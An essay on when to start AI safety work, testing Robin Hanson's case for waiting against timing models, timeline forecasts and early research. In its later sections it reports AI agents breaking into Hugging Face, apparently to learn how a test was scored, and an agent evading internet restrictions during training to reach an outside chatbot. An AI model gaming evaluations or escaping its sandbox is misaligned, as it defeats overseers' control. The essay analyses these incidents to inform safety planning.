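Hanson's favourite measure of lumpiness in innovation is citations. In every academic field, the few most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and most of the rest go to papers that each receive only a few. He finds the same pattern in other kinds of innovation. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have improved slightly unevenly since about 1800, but the largest jumps account for little of the total improvement.

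The locomotive data are better evidence than the citation data. Citations count how often a paper is mentioned, and a paper that made every later system ten times as powerful might get only a few times as many mentions as a useful one. Hanson acknowledges that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't capture. Neither measure covers a technology that does its own research, so someone can accept all of his data and still expect AI to be the first such technology.

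He told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if a better architecture, the overall design of a system, could improve performance a hundredfold, because one team could then suddenly get far ahead. If the improvement is 10%, he expects progress to stay fairly smooth. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is an obvious test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its introduction was equivalent to using 3 to 46 times more computing power, well above a 10% improvement. But Google published the design in 2017 and its rivals were soon using it, so nobody gained a long lead.

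Hanson also argued that jumps in narrow areas add up to smoother progress across a broad one, which fits 2026 well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and its later results pages, the best AI score was 0.5% around the test's release in March, 30% in July, and 63% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen much more steadily. Its top score has gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch gives that model 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier.

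An average looks smoother than its parts, though, and this one could hide a jump in AI research, the ability that matters most for foom. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If they are even roughly right, AI has begun to supply some of the effort in Bostrom's fraction, but Epoch's index doesn't yet show much acceleration from it.

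No company has kept its lead for long either. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was five points ahead of both.

Hanson has been mostly right so far that AI progress comes in small steps. This is weaker evidence against a sudden jump in capability than it appears, because Yudkowsky expects ordinary progress right up to the jump.

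### Reasons to start early without a jump

Early work on controlling AI can be valuable even if AI isn't unusually lumpy, because many safeguards take a long time to get working.

Laws take years to pass and take effect, even when nobody doubts that they are needed. The European Commission proposed the new product liability directive in September 2022, and it applies to products sold from December 2026. Britain's law commissions began their review of self-driving cars in 2018, Parliament passed the resulting Act in 2024, and the government planned to bring it fully into effect in late 2027. Insurance depends on such laws, and also on claims data, inspectors and capital, which insurers do not yet have for the largest AI losses. Hanson's proposed extra damages for near misses would need a law in place before the first near miss.

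Legislators can move much faster after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States had a law that limited the airlines' liability and set up a compensation fund for victims. Hanson could reasonably cite this as an example of people dealing with a problem when it arises. But Congress was mainly deciding who would pay, which is quicker than working out how to make something safe.

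Research can also be slow because some stages can't start until earlier ones are finished. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares it to building a skyscraper, where one storey has to be finished before the next is started. If research has many such stages, hiring ten times as many people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord is less sure of this than of his other points, and notes that examples from business suggest a lead time of only a couple of years.

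Some choices also become hard to reverse. The engineers who standardised email in 1982 didn't include a way to check who had sent a message, and companies have spent decades adding one to a system that everybody already used. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980: while a technology is easy to change, people can't foresee its harms, and by the time they can, changing it has become expensive. This supports Hanson's point that early planners know little, but it also shows that waiting can make problems harder to fix.

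AI offers clearer examples than email of why safety planning has to start early. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies others have downloaded. A government that replaces its soldiers with machines may find it hard to bring back people who could refuse an order. If an AI disaster kills everyone, neither compensation nor the interest earned by delaying safety spending for 20 years will help.

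### What to do first

These are reasons to start some work early, but they don't show which work. In his essay, Ord agrees with Hanson on one important point. He calls our poor view of distant problems nearsightedness, and thought in 2014 that specific research might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. The researcher might choose the wrong risk or approach, or do something others would have done anyway with better tools.

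Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. An hour spent persuading people to join a field might produce a hundred hours of their work later. Correcting a mistaken strategy or learning a skill also helps more if it happens sooner. Ord thought such work might be ten times as valuable if done early. He therefore recommended recruiting people and building up money and influence first, and doing most of the technical research in later decades.

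*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), gives a reason to do some technical work sooner. Many people will have had time to work on AI's dangers if it arrives in 50 years, but only the people working now can help if it arrives in ten. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or 10,000, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth of the effort.

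He compared work on AI that arrived "soon", within 20 years, with work on AI that arrived in the 50 years after that. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied the estimates, and he used the median of each. They thought early arrival only 0.22 times as likely. But they thought work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see that problem more clearly, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The relative value of working on early arrival was therefore

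0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase for good. What matters then is how much work each problem has already had. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought the later problem had received three times as much, which gives

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions, and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other. The estimates came from a handful of people who disagreed a lot, with answers for the first ratio running from 0.17 to 1.7.

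He counts arrival by 2035 as "soon", and many forecasters now think AI is about as likely to arrive before then as after. If the first ratio were 1 and the others hadn't changed, the two results would be 15 and 3, both favouring preparation for early arrival. The other ratios have surely changed, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, but only a big change would reverse the first result.

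There is still a case for some people to prepare for later dates. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if AI takes longer to arrive, the change will probably be slower and institutions will probably handle it better. Preventing an AI takeover in that case would preserve a more valuable future.

### What waiting earns and what it risks

A million dollars invested at 5% grows to $2.65 million in 20 years, but only $1.16 million in three. Hanson's argument about money is therefore much stronger if AI is many years away.

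The risk of waiting also depends on how soon AI is likely to arrive. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to prepare, and the AI that makes it necessary has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 0.5%, someone who starts today has about a 5% chance of being too late (1 − 0.995¹⁰). If it is 10%, the chance of being too late is 65%. The last column of the table multiplies a year's interest by the chance that the money can be spent before AI arrives.

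| Chance of arrival each year | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in five years | Expected value next year of $1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 7% | $1.04 |
| 2% | 18% | 26% | $1.03 |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | $1.00 |
| 10% | 65% | 79% | $0.95 |

Interest of 5% a year alone stops justifying a delay when the yearly chance of arrival reaches about 5%. Hanson's better argument for waiting is that people will know more later. If each year's new knowledge makes a dollar spent on safety 10% more useful, a dollar saved is worth $1.04 next year even when the yearly chance of arrival is 10% (1.05 × 1.10 × 0.90).

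That reply works only if knowledge accumulates while safety researchers wait. Some of it does, because companies keep building new systems. The rest comes from doing the research, so a planner who waits for it may still lack it when the AI arrives. Money for later research also has to be available, and a government that decides not to fund safety research this year won't save the budget for 2046.

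A high chance of early arrival is also a reason to prefer quick safeguards. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, a project that takes two years will be too late only 19% of the time. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

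Safety planning could wait if people could reliably see the danger ten years ahead. Hanson's tracking system is meant to provide that warning, but forecasts have been a poor signal. According to Ord, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for how far away AI was fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Anyone who had planned to start when AI was ten years away would have expected to wait four decades, but the ten-year mark would have passed within five years.

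### How the forecasts have done

In 2019, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. He rejected many researchers' guesses of 40 or 50 years because people tend to be overconfident about distant, abstract things. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. If a researcher says 10% of the way, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate.

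He added the condition that researchers keep working on similar problems with similar tools, but they didn't. He also expected most of the value to come from many specialised tools, and in 2022 he still expected AI systems to be about as specialised as human workers. By 2026, a few general models were running shops, writing most of some companies' software and breaking into computers.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time skilled people need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, a rate that would multiply it by 11 in a year. The article tentatively estimates that by March 2026 the best public models could do some software tasks that would take a person at least a month, if the results were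 easy to check.

Hanson's view still has some support. In a December 2025 essay, Ord found evidence that the cost of these long tasks was also rising exponentially. At the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, while a person cost about $120, though the o3 figure may be too high. No model had met Hong's standard for an employee by November 2026.

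AI is also still a small part of the economy, which was one of Hanson's reasons for patience in 2022. Reuters and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion and OpenAI more than $40 billion. Their combined revenue is about a third of 1% of American GDP. But revenue is a late indicator of danger, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without generating any.

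Current forecasts vary widely. Those from Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, come from Ord's essay. The blogger Scott Alexander gave his in *My AI Opinions* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last column shows the constant yearly chance that would roughly match each median. The panel's figure allows for a 20% chance that AI doesn't reach the forecast milestone this century.

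| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Even odds by | Spread | Rough yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Match top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 | 16% |
| Alexander | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 | 8% |
| Ord | Be able to take over if its aims were wrong, and double the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years away | 6% |
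| Erdil | Do all remote work | 2045 | Not given | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Outdo the top tenth of professionals in nearly all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 | 2% |

These forecasters are predicting different things, so some of their disagreement is about definitions. Forecasts also change quickly. The podcaster Rob Wiblin describes how timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and lengthened again later that year. Hanson is right to be suspicious of anyone who claims to know the date.

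Uncertainty isn't a reason to wait, though. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says AI will probably take about a decade to transform the world, but he still calls it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In *Broad Timelines*, he compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't, because the experts think that is possible too. At the panel's 2% a year, a safeguard that takes ten years and is started now has an 18% chance of being late. Planners would have to accept something close to Hanson's old estimate to think that nothing was urgent.

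Ord's worry about false alarms has held up better. He expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully, because so many news outlets treated an illustrative scenario set in that year as a firm prediction.

### Early research that people later used

An early success of safety research may be the best evidence that control work needs concrete systems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, partly as a step towards safer AI. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, asked which was better, and trained the robot on the answers. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 of them. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

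The researchers started well before the product existed, but they did have working systems to experiment on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues did something similar in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which warned that an AI might find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A decade later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored. The paper identified a real problem early, but ten years wasn't enough time to solve it.

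More abstract research has a weaker record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, started early because it expected the problem to be hard, and it spent years on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason. Developers have made little use of them, as Hanson would have predicted, because the researchers had no system to study. In January 2024 the institute, which still thinks the problem is hard, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

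Hanson was less successful at judging when the concrete work should begin. In the 2019 interview, three years before ChatGPT appeared, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts described Christiano's plan to make systems like the neural networks of the time safe. Hanson said he had no objection to the plan if such systems might reach human level within 20 years, but he thought this unlikely.

### The pauses of 2026

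Developers can also gain time by pausing their work. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

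On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then paused all other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By November, Hong was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

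These pauses support Hanson in one respect. The failures were limited, and the companies eventually noticed them and stopped to fix them, even though nobody had planned the details in 2019. Pausing also put the companies at a disadvantage, since rivals kept working.

But the pauses lasted weeks, while many of the safeguards discussed above take years. A company that pauses for two weeks can install a better filter if somebody has already designed one, but it can't train a new generation of researchers or pass a law in that time. The second OpenAI incident suggests that the first pause didn't fix everything.

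The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Anthropic had publicly pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped the pledge in February, five months before the summer's disclosures. Companies can abandon early commitments before they are needed, which is a problem for people who favour early planning as well as for Hanson.

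### Whether Hanson's own condition has been met

Hanson wanted to wait for detailed knowledge, which now exists for AI agents that use computers. OpenAI and Anthropic know which restrictions their agents got around, and METR has studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was already a fine time to work on actual problems such as hacking. By his own rule, work on controlling these agents should be under way and involve far more than the hundred people he once thought enough.

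Under the rule, the answer is different for systems nobody has built, such as an AI that could run a large company for years or redesign itself without help. Although Hanson can fairly say that those designs may look nothing like today's, today's agents are a much better guide to them than the technology of the year 1000 was to nuclear weapons, and largely the same companies are building both.

A few companies also hold most of the detail, so the evidence Hanson wants to wait for may never reach legislators, insurers or independent researchers on its own. They would first need reporting rules and access for outside investigators, which also take time to set up.
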